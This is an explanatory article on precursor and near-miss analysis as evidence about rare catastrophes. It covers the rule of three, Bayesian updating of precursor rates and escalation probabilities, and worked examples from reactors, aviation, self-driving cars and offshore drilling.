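# Precursors and near misses as statistical evidence about catastrophes that have not happened

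## What is a precursor, and why count precursors when no catastrophe has happened?

Precursor analysis is a family of methods for estimating how often a catastrophe will happen by studying events that could have led to one but did not. Engineers and regulators use it when a catastrophe is too rare or too terrible for them to wait and count cases, such as a reactor meltdown, a collision between two airliners, or an explosion at a chemical plant. A precursor is an observed event or condition that is part of a possible path to a catastrophe but did not end in one. For example, a reactor loses its outside power supply, but the backup generators start as they should.

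Such methods are needed because a regulator, insurer or operator often has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a system that has so far run without one. The amount of operation over which events are counted is called the exposure, T, and is measured in units such as reactor-years, flights, miles or conversations with a language model. The obvious estimate of the catastrophe rate is the number of catastrophes divided by T. With no catastrophes, this estimate is zero, which hardly anyone believes.

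### What a clean record can show

Zero is a bad estimate of the rate of an event that has not happened yet, even if the event is not especially rare. Quigley, Bedford and Walls give the example of an event that happens on average once in 20 years in *Estimating Rate of Occurrence of Rare Events with Empirical Bayes*, a paper about train derailments in the UK. Such an event has a 60% chance of not happening in any given ten years. After ten years without one, dividing the number of events by the number of years gives a rate of zero. If the event then happens in year eleven, the estimate jumps to 0.091 a year, nearly double the true rate of 0.05.

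A more useful question is how high the rate could be before a record this clean became surprising. Suppose that catastrophes happen independently of one another, at a constant rate λ per unit of exposure. Their number then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none in exposure T is exp(−λT). The higher the rate, the smaller that probability. Set it to 5% and solve:

exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T.

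By the rule of three, if no event has occurred in exposure T, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/T. For example, if a hypothetical fleet of 100 reactors has run for ten years without core damage, the exposure is 1,000 reactor-years and the bound is 0.003 per reactor-year. For the whole fleet, the bound is 0.3 per year, or about one accident every three years. Ten years without an accident cannot rule out any rate below that at 95% confidence.

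The 95% bound means that if the true rate were above 0.003, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.003, because that claim would require a prior view about which rates are plausible. The bound is also not a best guess. One alternative that Quigley and colleagues mention is the rate at which a clean record would have had a 50% chance, which is 0.69/T, or about 0.0007 per reactor-year here. The same ten years can therefore yield zero, 0.0007 or 0.003, depending on the convention. These figures all assume a constant rate, so if the operator has rebuilt half the plant since year five, the early years are weaker evidence about the current rate than their number suggests.

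Quigley and colleagues prefer to use data on other hazards. Their data covered 59 kinds of event that can derail a passenger train, more than half of which had not occurred in six years. They fitted one distribution to the rates of all 59, then adjusted each rate towards its own record. Their fitted figures give a rate of roughly 2 per 10 billion train-miles for a kind of event that has not occurred in about 1.5 billion, which is a tenth of the upper limit from the rule of three. This seems sensible if the hazards resemble one another and some of them have happened, but a catastrophe without comparable hazards needs another kind of evidence.

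### Why not just wait?

More exposure would help, and by the rule of three, showing that a rate is below λ takes a clean record of about 3/λ. Kalra and Paddock worked this out for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND. Their benchmark was the rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If F is the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, the chance of driving that mile safely is R = 1 − F, and n clean miles support the claim that the true rate is below F with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ. Solving for n gives ln(1 − C)/ln(R), which is about 3/F when F is small and C is 95%. Meeting the benchmark at that confidence takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

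That distance is the minimum, since it assumes no deaths. If one death occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, by the same Poisson arithmetic. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, requires observing about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock estimate that this would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as deadly as human drivers, or about 400 years of driving for their fleet. Showing a lower death rate takes proportionally more miles, so showing a rate one tenth of the human one requires ten times as many miles without a death.

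When they wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, had reached 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, but it does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result in the areas where it drives. Instead, it compares milder outcomes that are common enough to measure: crashes with a serious injury or worse, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes with any reported injury. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be as strong evidence about the injury rate as 275 million miles without a death would be about the death rate.

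Cars are also the easy example, because many people already die on the roads and a new kind of car can accumulate miles quickly. Showing that a reactor design damages its core less than once in 10,000 reactor-years takes 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, which would take a fleet of 100 reactors three centuries. Waiting for failures to count is hardly an option either. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, argues that high-hazard industries in general can't rely on the trial and error by which organisations normally learn, because the consequences of an accident are too severe.

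### What counts as a precursor

Aviation began collecting precursors after a near miss at one airline was followed by a fatal crash at another. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions for Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots had reported it and their company had warned its other crews, but there was no channel for warning crews at other airlines. This episode led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator.

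In a similar case in nuclear power, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio dealt with a stuck relief valve a year and a half before the same fault contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, but the lesson did not spread beyond Davis-Besse. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now has its own programme to screen plant events for precursors.

*Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther, 2004) brought several of these traditions together. It came from a workshop that the US National Academy of Engineering held in July 2003, a few months after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The participants did not agree on what a precursor is. The organising committee's summary, *The Accident Precursors Project* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004), uses a deliberately broad definition, "the conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead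 up to accidents". This includes earthquakes as well as equipment failures and human errors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the word only for events above a threshold of severity, such as the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two.

If analysts set a high threshold for what counts as a precursor, they get a short list of events that plainly matter but miss the dangerous ones that nobody thought to define. A low threshold yields plenty of events, but most are many steps from any harm, and the few that matter are hard to find. The committee adds that a precise definition may be impossible for a technology that is new or has no quantitative risk analysis.

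A near miss is a precursor that came so close to harm that a small change in circumstances would have caused it. Tamuz similarly defines a near accident as an event that did no damage but could have "under slightly different circumstances". The United crew had a near miss. A faulty valve that could do harm only if three other things also failed is a precursor, but hardly a near miss.

Precursors come in at least three kinds, which are worth distinguishing because the evidence about how each might turn into a catastrophe differs.

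- An initiating event that safeguards stopped. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse began a sequence that could have ended in a damaged core, and the operators halted it.
- A safeguard found broken when nothing was challenging it. In 2002 inspectors found serious corrosion at Davis-Besse, this time in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, one of the barriers that keep the coolant in. No accident was under way.
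- A milder outcome on the same scale as the catastrophe. A car crash that breaks someone's leg is an example, if the catastrophe of interest is a fatal crash.

With an initiating event, the analyst has to estimate how often the remaining safeguards would have failed. With a broken safeguard, the analyst has to estimate how likely a challenge was while it was broken, so the length of that time is part of the data. With a milder outcome, such as a non-fatal crash, the event is already over and there is no later failure to estimate. The analyst instead needs to know how outcomes are distributed by severity, and whether the mild and the fatal ones come from the same sort of crash.

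### From precursors to a catastrophe rate

All three kinds fit one formula:

catastrophe rate = precursor rate × q + rate by bypass routes.

The precursor rate is the expected number of precursors per unit of exposure. The escalation probability, q, is the probability that a precursor becomes a catastrophe. (For milder outcomes, q is the expected number of catastrophes per milder event.) A bypass route is a path to catastrophe that produces none of the precursors being counted. Where there are several types of precursor, the analyst multiplies each type's rate by its own q and adds the results. A single path can run through more than one precursor, so this sum can count the same path twice. For example, a power cut that meets a broken generator is one route to a damaged core, but an analyst might add it once under power cuts and again under generators.

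The precursor rate is usually the easiest part to estimate if the count is complete. Britain's railways, for example, can automatically record every train that passes a red signal. But the number of voluntary reports in a year is a poor guide to the number of events. Voluntary reports to the aviation system rose tenfold between 1983 and 1991 while accident rates stayed roughly constant, according to *Flirting with Disaster* in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

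The escalation probability, q, is harder to estimate. Suppose the 1,000 clean reactor-years included 60 losses of outside power, none of which damaged a core. The precursor rate is then 0.06 per reactor-year, and 60 events are enough to estimate it reasonably well. For q we have 60 trials with no catastrophe, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/60, or 0.05. Multiplying the two gives a bound of 0.003 per reactor-year, the same as before counting precursors, because the number of precursors, n, cancels: (n/T) × (3/n) = 3/T. Counting precursors therefore tightens the bound only if some knowledge of q comes from outside the clean record.

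Suppose each reactor has two backup generators, either of which can protect the core alone, and thousands of test starts show that each fails one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both generators fail together one time in 2,500, and the estimated rate of core damage from power cuts drops to 0.000024 per reactor-year, about 125 times lower than the bound. The method is appealing because it bases the estimate on power cuts and generator tests, which people have seen many times, even though nobody in this example has seen a core melt.

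The estimate also assumes that the failures are independent. If one generator failure in ten also disables the other generator, perhaps because both use the same contaminated fuel, then q is at least 1 in 500 and the estimate rises at least fivefold. The National Academy of Engineering committee warns that risk models can wrongly include this assumption. It sees precursor data as a partial remedy, because when two failures tend to occur together, precursors that involve both will turn up more often than the model predicts.

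For milder outcomes, what we know about q tends to come from another population. The figures Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers give about one death for every 70 reported injuries. Applying that ratio to self-driving cars assumes that they crash in the same mix of ways as people do, and they may not. Waymo gives a related reason for counting deaths together with serious injuries. If only the injuries were counted, a technology that caused deaths but very few serious injuries would look much safer than it was.

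Such a technology would be killing people by a bypass route, and the last term of the formula covers such cases. The aviation reporting system does not accept reports of sabotage, so its reports leave out the route to a deliberate crash, however well they cover pilots' mistakes. Counting more precursors does not shrink the bypass term. In the reactor example, the clean record shows only that bypass routes together cause core damage less than about 0.003 times per reactor-year, which is the rule of three again. To put the total near 0.000024, an analyst needs a separate reason to think that the uncounted routes are rarer still. Whether a precursor count can improve on the rule of three therefore depends on where q comes from and how large the bypass term is.

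## If there have been many near misses and no catastrophe, is that good news or bad news?

Suppose two chemical plants have each run for 100 years without an explosion, one with 10 near misses and the other with 50. The plant with 50 looks more dangerous because it came close to disaster five times as often. It also looks better protected because its safeguards have worked all 50 times. Both arguments are sound but incomplete, and which one outweighs the other depends on what the analyst knew before the near misses happened.

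### What the counts can show on their own

As in the reactor example, the number of precursors cancels out of the rule-of-three upper bound on the catastrophe rate. For the plant with 10 near misses, the precursor rate is 0.1 a year and the escalation probability q could be as high as 0.3. For the plant with 50, the precursor rate is 0.5 a year and q could be as high as 0.06. Multiplying the two gives a bound of 0.03 catastrophes a year for both plants.

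This is more than a quirk of the rule of three. It follows from a property of random events that statisticians call Poisson thinning. Suppose precursors occur independently at rate μ, and each one escalates with probability q, whatever happened to the others. The probability of exactly n harmless precursors and k catastrophes in exposure T is the chance of n + k events in total, times the chance that k of them escalate:

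exp(−μT) (μT)ⁿ⁺ᵏ/(n+k)! × (n+k)!/(n! k!) × qᵏ(1−q)ⁿ

The factorials of n + k cancel, and the rest splits into two ordinary Poisson probabilities:

[exp(−μqT) (μqT)ᵏ/k!] × [exp(−μ(1−q)T) (μ(1−q)T)ⁿ/n!]

The left bracket contains only the number of catastrophes and their rate, μq, and the right bracket contains only the number of harmless precursors and their rate, μ(1−q), so the two counts are independent. If someone already knew μ and q, learning that a plant had 50 harmless precursors in a century would not change their estimate of the chance that it also had an explosion in that century.

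In practice, μ and q are unknown. The catastrophe rate μq and the harmless-precursor rate μ(1−q) can be any pair of positive numbers, so a high count of harmless precursors fits a high catastrophe rate and a tiny one equally well. To learn about catastrophes from harmless precursors, the analyst has to assume some link between the two rates, for example that at most one precursor in 100 escalates.

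That belief can come from a model of how the plant works. One common model is an event tree, which multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the conditional probability that each safeguard then works or fails (Zimmerman and Bier, *Risk Assessment of Extreme Events*). The belief can also come from extrapolating the severity of the near misses, or from a prior, which is a probability distribution for what the analyst thought before seeing the record.

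### How one near miss moves the estimate

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior for each unknown, then gives more weight to the values that make the observed data more probable. Two standard priors keep the algebra easy. A Gamma(a, b) prior for the precursor rate μ acts like having already seen a precursors in exposure b, so its mean is a/b. A Beta(c, d) prior for the escalation probability q acts like having already seen c + d precursors, of which c escalated, so its mean is c/(c+d). We assume for now that the analyst's beliefs about μ and q are independent.

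The probability of seeing N precursors in exposure T, all of them harmless, is proportional to μᴺ exp(−μT) × (1−q)ᴺ. The prior densities have the same shape: μᵃ⁻¹ exp(−bμ) for the rate and qᶜ⁻¹(1−q)ᵈ⁻¹ for the escalation probability. Multiplying prior and data just adds the exponents, so the updated distributions are Gamma(a+N, b+T) and Beta(c, d+N). The expected catastrophe rate is the product of their means:

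(a+N)/(b+T) × c/(c+d+N)

Each harmless precursor increases N, which raises the first fraction because precursors look more frequent, and lowers the second because they look less likely to escalate. The part of the estimate that depends on N is (a+N)/(c+d+N), which equals 1 − (c+d−a)/(c+d+N). So each near miss raises the estimate if c + d is greater than a, lowers it if c + d is less than a, and leaves it unchanged if they are equal.

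The comparison makes intuitive sense because a new near miss has more effect on the analyst's estimate of whichever quantity they knew less about. The sum c + d measures how much evidence they already had about q, counted in precursors, and a does the same for the precursor rate. The table gives the expected number of catastrophes per year for three analysts, after 100 years without one.

| What the analyst knew beforehand | a, b | c, d | No near misses | 10 near misses | 50 near misses |
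|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot about q | 1, 1 | 1, 999 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 | 0.00048 |
| Equally much about both | 10, 20 | 1, 9 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| A lot about the precursor rate | 300, 1,000 | 1, 9 | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.0053 |

The analyst who knows a lot about q might have learned it from thousands of tests of the plant's safety valves. Fifty harmless near misses lower that analyst's estimate of q only from 0.001 to 0.00095, but they raise the estimated precursor rate about fiftyfold, and the estimated catastrophe rate with it, so they are bad news. After the first 10 near misses, one more would raise the estimated catastrophe rate by 9%, and it would take another nine years without a near miss to bring it back down. However many harmless precursors occur, the estimate cannot pass c/(b+T), or about 0.01 a year here, because the estimate of q keeps falling as they accumulate.

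An analyst who knows a lot about the precursor rate might be assessing a new flood barrier on a river with a long record, say 300 floods in 1,000 years. The analyst knows roughly how often floods come, but not whether the barrier will hold. Another flood adds little to the estimate of the flood rate but is a valuable test of the barrier, so each flood that the barrier withstands is good news.

The analyst in the middle row has a prior with a = c + d, which makes beliefs about the catastrophe rate independent of beliefs about the rate of harmless precursors. The thinning result therefore applies in full, and the number of near misses doesn't change the analyst's beliefs about the catastrophe rate.

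People who disagree about whether a near miss is reassuring are often thinking about different moments in it. When the alarm sounds, before the outcome is known, the news is bad because all three analysts raise their estimates of how often precursors occur. When the operators bring the plant under control, the news is good because all three lower their estimates of q. After 10 near misses, the eleventh raises the first analyst's estimate of the precursor rate by 9% and lowers their estimate of q by 0.1%. It raises the flood analyst's estimate of the precursor rate by 0.3% and lowers their estimate of q by about 5%.

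### The dispute over nuclear near misses

Risk analysts have argued about this for decades. In 1990 Stan Kaplan published a Bayesian analysis of near misses using the space shuttle as an example, and Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh published a paper on what near misses imply for risk assessment. More recently, people have discussed the question in informal writing about nuclear war, where there are many stories of narrow escapes but no case of the catastrophe itself.

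*What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, an essay on global risks, treats near misses as bad news. It cites industrial research that found 50 to 100 near misses for every accident, and other surveys that found 300, 600 or 3,000. The essay uses a figure of 100 and estimates that the world has about one near miss a year, counting epidemics and international crises as well as nuclear alerts. It concludes that a global catastrophe could happen in the next 50 to 100 years.

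In the formula, this treats q as fixed at 1 in 100, as if c + d were infinite. Every near miss then raises the estimated risk, and the absence of a war has no effect on q. One commenter objected that two categories of hazard, nuclear and biological, were not enough to justify 1 in 100. The commenter's own figures for nuclear winter ran from 0.21% to 63% per century, depending on whether a year of cold war has 0.1 near misses or one, and whether one near miss in 3,000 or one in 100 escalates. Borrowing a ratio from industry does not narrow this 300-fold range.

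The essay also suggests that most nuclear near misses, perhaps nine in ten, are still secret. If q is fixed, more near misses mean a higher risk of war, but they also make that value of q harder to believe, given that no war has happened. If there have been 50 near misses and each had a 1 in 100 chance of starting a war, the chance of no war is about 61%, so the record is unsurprising. If there have been 500, the chance is 0.7%. In that case the essay concludes that we live in an improbable world, but a simpler explanation is that q is well below 1 in 100.

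Grilo (2024), in *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, divides years into ordinary and high-risk, and counts a high-risk year without a catastrophe as a near miss. Suppose the chance that a high-risk year turns catastrophic is either 50% or 5%. Twenty near-miss years in a row are about 375,000 times as likely at 5% as at 50%. A long run of near misses is therefore strong evidence that each was less dangerous than it looked, and Grilo adds that many of them were perhaps not near misses at all.

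But near misses are not good news overall in Grilo's model, because they raise the estimated chance of a catastrophe next year. After N near-miss years out of T, the chance that a high-risk year turns catastrophic is 1/(1/p + N), where p is the prior estimate of that chance. The chance that next year is high-risk is (1+N)/(1/r + T), where r is the prior estimate for that. The chance of a catastrophe next year is the product of the two, which rises with N because near misses raise the second chance proportionally more than they lower the first.

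This result depends on the priors. Grilo's formulas are a version of the Gamma and Beta calculation with a = 1 and c + d = 1/p. Since p is less than one, c + d is always greater than a, so the total must rise. A historian with good independent evidence about how often high-risk years occur, but little idea of how they end, would use a larger a and could reach the opposite answer.

There is also a mistake at the end of the post about how large the rise can be. Grilo says that near misses can at most double the risk if r is one half, but the closing formulas swap the two priors. By Grilo's earlier formula, the maximum increase is a factor of 1/p, regardless of r. Ten near-miss years multiply the estimated risk by 1.8 if p is one half, and by 10 if p is 1 in 100. Few people would start by assuming that half of all nuclear crises end in war, so the larger figure seems more relevant.

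If a nuclear war would have killed everyone who might now be counting near misses, then anyone doing the count is certain to find a record without such a war. Some people argue that this record is therefore no evidence about q. On that view, near misses can only be bad news, because they raise the estimated precursor rate while q stays roughly at its prior value. The essay on global risks considers this kind of selection but finds no need for it, because if hundreds of near misses normally precede one accident, a few dozen without a war are unsurprising. Philosophers still disagree about what survivors should infer from their own survival. The problem hardly arises for reactors and aircraft, since the analysts would be around to record an accident.

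### When the precursor rate and q are linked

So far the analyst's beliefs about μ and q have been independent, which is often unrealistic. Bad maintenance, for example, can cause more precursors and make each one harder to stop. Suppose a plant is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful plant has 0.1 precursors a year, of which 1 in 1,000 escalates. A careless plant has 0.5 a year, of which 1 in 100 escalates. In 100 years a careful plant has about 10 precursors and a careless one about 50, so the count is enough to tell them apart. With 10 harmless near misses, the expected catastrophe rate is 0.0001 a year. With 50, it is 0.005, so five times as many near misses now imply 50 times the risk.

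A plant that records more near misses can also be the safer one. Suppose a thorough plant logs every small leak and records 0.5 precursors a year, of which 1 in 10,000 would escalate to catastrophe. A lax plant logs only the frightening ones and records 0.1 a year, of which 1 in 200 would escalate. The thorough plant's catastrophe rate is then 0.00005 a year, and the lax plant's is 0.0005. An analyst therefore needs to know why two near-miss counts differ before comparing them.

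The stages of a single accident can depend on one another too. Bier and Yi (1995) criticised earlier Bayesian methods for assuming that successive failures in an accident were independent, when learning about such dependence is one of the main benefits of studying precursors. They pointed out that a safety system may have several failure probabilities, such as one in routine tests and another in an accident that has already disabled other equipment. These probabilities differ because the accident changes the conditions, but they are correlated because the same components have to work in both cases. Bier and Yi developed a family of priors for such pairs of probabilities.

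A small example shows how much the correlation can matter. Suppose an analyst thinks that a backup generator is equally likely to be sound or poor. A sound generator fails in 1% of tests and 2% of real power cuts, and a poor one in 5% and 20%. Before any tests, the analyst expects the generator to fail in 11% of real power cuts. Engineers then test it 200 times and it fails twice, a result about 140 times as likely with a sound generator as with a poor one. The expected failure rate in a real power cut drops to about 2%, even though nobody has yet observed the generator in one. If the analyst had thought that test results were unrelated to performance in real power cuts, the estimate would have stayed at 11%.

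The analyst therefore needs a way to state the strength of this link. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) proposes copulas, which are functions that join separate distributions into a joint one. The analyst describes their beliefs about test failures and accident failures separately, then chooses a copula that sets how strongly evidence about one should change their beliefs about the other. The paper applies this method to hypothetical precursor data. Copulas are a convenient way to express a belief about dependence, but that belief still needs evidence, and records of real accidents are scarce.

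### Comparing the estimators

Several methods can turn a list of precursors into one catastrophe rate, and they can give different answers for the same data. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a 1998 conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared four of them on precursors at US reactors from 1990 to 1993. The simplest adds up the conditional core damage probabilities (CCDPs) of all the events and divides by the exposure. An event's CCDP is its q, the modelled probability that it would have led to core damage. The other three are named after the researchers who proposed them: Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson.

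In theory, the CCDP sum is too high on average. One reason is that it double counts the coincidence of a power cut and a broken generator. Suppose this is the only way the core can be damaged, and the plant has a single generator. Power cuts happen 0.06 times per reactor-year and the generator is broken 1% of the time, so the true rate is 0.0006 per reactor-year. In 1,000 reactor-years there are about 60 power cuts, each with a CCDP of 0.01, which add up to 0.6. The generator is also broken for about 10 of those reactor-years, and the chance of a power cut while it is broken adds another 0.6. The sum is 1.2, or 0.0012 per reactor-year, which is twice the true rate.

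Because nobody knows the true rate of core damage, comparing estimators on real reactor data can show how much they differ but not which is most accurate. The Los Alamos paper acknowledges this, and its statements about bias rest on theory alone. Simulation avoids the problem because the researcher chooses the true rate, generates artificial records from it and checks each estimator against it. Bier and Yi (1995) used simulation in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* to find out which of the proposed estimators suit practical use.

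Counting precursors instead of catastrophes reduces random error, but any error in q makes the estimate wrong by the same factor. Suppose an invented plant has 0.5 precursors a year and a true q of 1 in 1,000, so that its true catastrophe rate is 0.0005 a year. An analyst who counts only catastrophes over 100 years will estimate zero about 95% of the time. Otherwise, the estimate will be at least 0.01, or 20 times too high. An analyst who counts precursors and multiplies by the correct q will typically be within about 14% of the true rate. If that analyst's q is ten times too high, however, the estimate will be about ten times too high in every record, and counting more precursors will make it more precise without correcting the error.

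### Borrowing q from similar systems

If a system's own record provides little information about q, data from other systems may help, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give them. El-Gheriani (2017), in *Modeling Rare Events Under Uncertainties*, a thesis on offshore oil and gas accidents, warns that simply averaging data across sources can be quite misleading. For example, if one source reports 1 failure in 10 trials and another reports 1 in 1,000, the average of the two rates is about 5%, while pooling the trials gives 0.2%. Neither calculation accounts for the fact that the sources could differ for good reasons.

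A hierarchical Bayesian analysis assumes that each system has its own q, drawn from a common distribution whose shape is also unknown. The analyst puts a prior on the shape, called a hyper-prior, and estimates the shape and the q values together. Quigley and colleagues similarly fitted one distribution to 59 train derailment hazards, but they then treated the fitted shape as known. With a hyper-prior, the final answer reflects the analyst's uncertainty about the shape.

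The data from other systems now determine c and d in the earlier formula, so the analyst no longer has to guess them. Suppose ten similar plants have each had 100 precursors, and 10 of those 1,000 precursors escalated. If every plant had exactly one escalation, the plants are evidently much alike, and their shared q of 1% is a strong prior for an eleventh plant, carrying perhaps as much weight as 1,000 precursors. If the eleventh plant then has 50 harmless near misses, its estimated q only falls from 0.01 to 0.0095. But if one plant had all ten escalations, the plants clearly differ, and the same 1% average might carry only as much weight as 10 precursors. The 50 harmless near misses would then lower the estimate to 0.0017.

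This is also a good reason to distrust the borrowed ratio in the nuclear war essay. Its figures for other industries range from 50 to 3,000 near misses per accident. With that much variation, a ratio of 1 in 100 is a weak prior, and the nuclear record itself should be weighted heavily.

*Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (Yang, Khan and Lye, 2013) applied the method to Deepwater Horizon, the Gulf of Mexico drilling rig where a 2010 accident killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill, and compared it with a conventional Bayesian analysis of the same case. The hierarchical version could use indirect data from other sources, could represent differences between those sources, and responded more strongly when the precursor data changed. These are sensible properties for an estimator, but none of them measures accuracy, and responding strongly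 to precursors helps only if the precursors are informative. A follow-up, *Risk assessment of rare events* (Yang, Khan and colleagues, 2015), used the approach to update the estimated risk of an offshore blowout as new information came in. It also looked for the single most informative precursor and used it to estimate how bad the blowout would be.

Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014), in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis*, linked accidents and near accidents more explicitly, again for offshore blowouts. They used a multinomial model, in which every event ends in exactly one of several outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes add up to one. If more events end harmlessly, the estimated share that end in a blowout falls. They report that their method did better than conventional ones. But the multinomial model describes how events end, not how often they begin,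 so an analyst who used it without also updating the precursor rate would treat every near miss as good news.

### Assuming the worst

All these methods need a complete prior for q, and with no catastrophes on record, the exact shape of that prior strongly affects the answer. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, point out that standard priors suit problems with plenty of failure data, where the data soon outweigh the prior. When a safety-critical robot fails catastrophically, however, its engineers normally redesign it, which makes the old data obsolete. The record of the current design is therefore almost always clean, and an analyst who takes it at face value will be too optimistic.

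Their answer is conservative Bayesian inference, a method other researchers developed for safety-critical software. The analyst states only as much of a prior as they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this unsafe state can never lead to a catastrophe." Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The analyst finds the one that gives the highest expected q after the clean record, and reports that value.

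Call the stated confidence θ. The worst prior turns out to be very simple, with probability θ that q is zero and all the remaining probability on a single value, q*. If q* were very large, N harmless precursors would have nearly ruled it out. If it were very small, it would add little risk. The most damaging value lies in between, close to 1/(N+1). Substituting that value gives an upper limit on the expected q:

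(1−θ)/θ × 1/(N+1) × (1 − 1/(N+1))ᴺ

The last factor is about 0.37 when N is large. With θ at 90%, the limit is 0.0039 after 10 harmless precursors and 0.0008 after 50. Although the limit is lower after 50, multiplying by the precursor rate, N/T, with T at 100 years, gives about 0.0004 catastrophes a year in both cases, because the number of near misses cancels again. For any large N the result is roughly 0.04/T, so an analyst who assumes the worst learns almost nothing from the near misses beyond what the clean record already provided.

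The figure is still far below the 3/T from the rule of three. Part of the gap is because the figure is an expected rate and 3/T is a 95% bound, but most of it comes from θ. Raising θ from 90% to 99% divides the limit by 11, and lowering it to 50% multiplies it by 9. So the estimate is only as good as the argument for θ, which might be that the engineers followed a strict safety standard.

Zhao and colleagues tried the method on a simulated underwater robot that has to find and turn valves, sometimes in muddy water where it is more likely to fail. They set the true probability of a catastrophic failure from the unsafe state at 1 in 100,000 per step. After 49 simulated missions without such a failure, and with θ at 90%, the method's estimate was 3.2 in 100,000. The estimate was about three times too high, an error in the safe direction, even though the prior put 90% of its weight on the incorrect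 value of zero.

The method can also underestimate the risk. By the formula, it gives an estimate of 3.2 in 100,000 after roughly 1,300 harmless steps in the unsafe state. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000, a robot would still get through that many steps without a catastrophe more than a quarter of the time, and the estimate would then be about 30 times too low. The method allows for the worst prior consistent with the analyst's stated confidence, but its estimate can still be too low if that confidence was misplaced.

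## When does a fall in precursors mean a fall in catastrophes?

The estimates so far describe a single system over a single period. A regulator more often has to compare. A plant has had half as many near misses this year as last, or one airline has half as many as another, and someone has to decide whether the chance of a catastrophe differs by half as well. With several types of precursor, each with its own rate μ and escalation probability q, the basic formula becomes

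catastrophe rate = μ₁q₁ + μ₂q₂ + … + B,

where B is the rate by bypass routes. We can rely on the total to fall in step with the number of precursors only under five conditions:

- The precursors and the catastrophes share a cause, so that a change which removes precursors also removes the beginnings of catastrophes.
- The bypass term, B, is small.
- Each q stays the same.
- The mix of mild and severe precursors stays the same.
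- Nobody has removed precursors selectively because they were easy to see.

Inferring only the direction of the change requires weaker assumptions. B can be large as long as it does not grow. If precursors halve, q can rise as long as it stays below twice its earlier value.

When precursors and catastrophes are correlated only because they share a cause, a fall in precursors may not mean a fall in catastrophes. A plant whose workers often cut their fingers may also be more likely to explode, because careless managers neglect both gloves and pressure valves. If the managers then buy gloves but still neglect the valves, cut fingers become rarer while an explosion remains as likely as before. In the formula, a cut finger has a q of zero and every explosion belongs in B, even if the two were closely correlated before.

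*Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) explains that a precursor stops short of an accident because an aggravating factor was missing, a protection worked, or both. If the aggravating factors or the protections change, so does q. On several shuttle flights before Challenger was lost, hot gas leaked past the rubber seals in the booster rockets. In Corcoran's account, any launch with such a leak would have destroyed the vehicle in cold enough weather. The number of leaks on warm days was therefore a poor basis for estimating the risk of a cold-weather launch.

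### Two worked examples

Suppose a plant has 100 precursors a year. Ninety are mild, with a q of 0.00001, and ten are severe, with a q of 0.001. The mild ones contribute 0.0009 catastrophes a year and the severe ones 0.01, for a total of 0.0109. A safety campaign then removes 80 of the mild ones. The count falls by 80%, but the catastrophe rate falls by only about 7%, to 0.0101. If the campaign had removed eight of the severe ones instead, the count would have fallen by 8% and the catastrophe rate by 73%.

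The average q rose from about 0.0001 to 0.0005 because severe events now make up half of the total instead of a tenth, even though the q for each type of event stayed the same. The obvious remedy is to weight each precursor by its q before adding them up. Collier's *Regional risk monitoring with the Precursor Indicator Model* describes a tool of this kind for Britain's railways, which combines a range of precursors into one weighted risk figure. A weighted figure would show the 7% fall correctly, but only if we knew both values of q.

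Weighting precursors doesn't account for catastrophes that occur by bypass routes. Suppose another plant averages 0.01 catastrophes a year, half of them through the precursors it counts and half by bypass routes. Halving the precursors lowers the rate through them from 0.005 to 0.0025 but leaves the bypass rate at 0.005, so the total falls by a quarter. Bypass routes now account for two thirds of the remaining risk, so halving the precursors again lowers the total by only a sixth. Eliminating the precursors entirely would still leave half of the original risk.

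### What repairs do to the record

In a well-run industry, a near miss leads to a repair. *A Note on Probability Quantification for Protective System Efficacy Analysis* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2022) describes the usual sequence, in which investigators look for the root cause and the operator then makes a change to stop it happening again. Each near miss on record therefore happened in a version of the system that has since been changed.

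Their example is a reactor at the South Texas Project that shut down automatically from full power in December 1995. Three of its 57 control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, halted a few inches short of full insertion, but the safety margin was large enough to keep the reactor shut down. The rods had passed their drop test after the last refuelling. Investigators traced the fault to fuel assemblies that became prone to buckling after a period of irradiation, and the manufacturer later modified the design.

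Once plants use the modified fuel, it is unclear how an analyst should count this event. Counting it as an ordinary precursor overstates the risk from a fault that engineers have fixed, but deleting it discards evidence that the standard test can miss a fault of this kind, and the test may be missing others.

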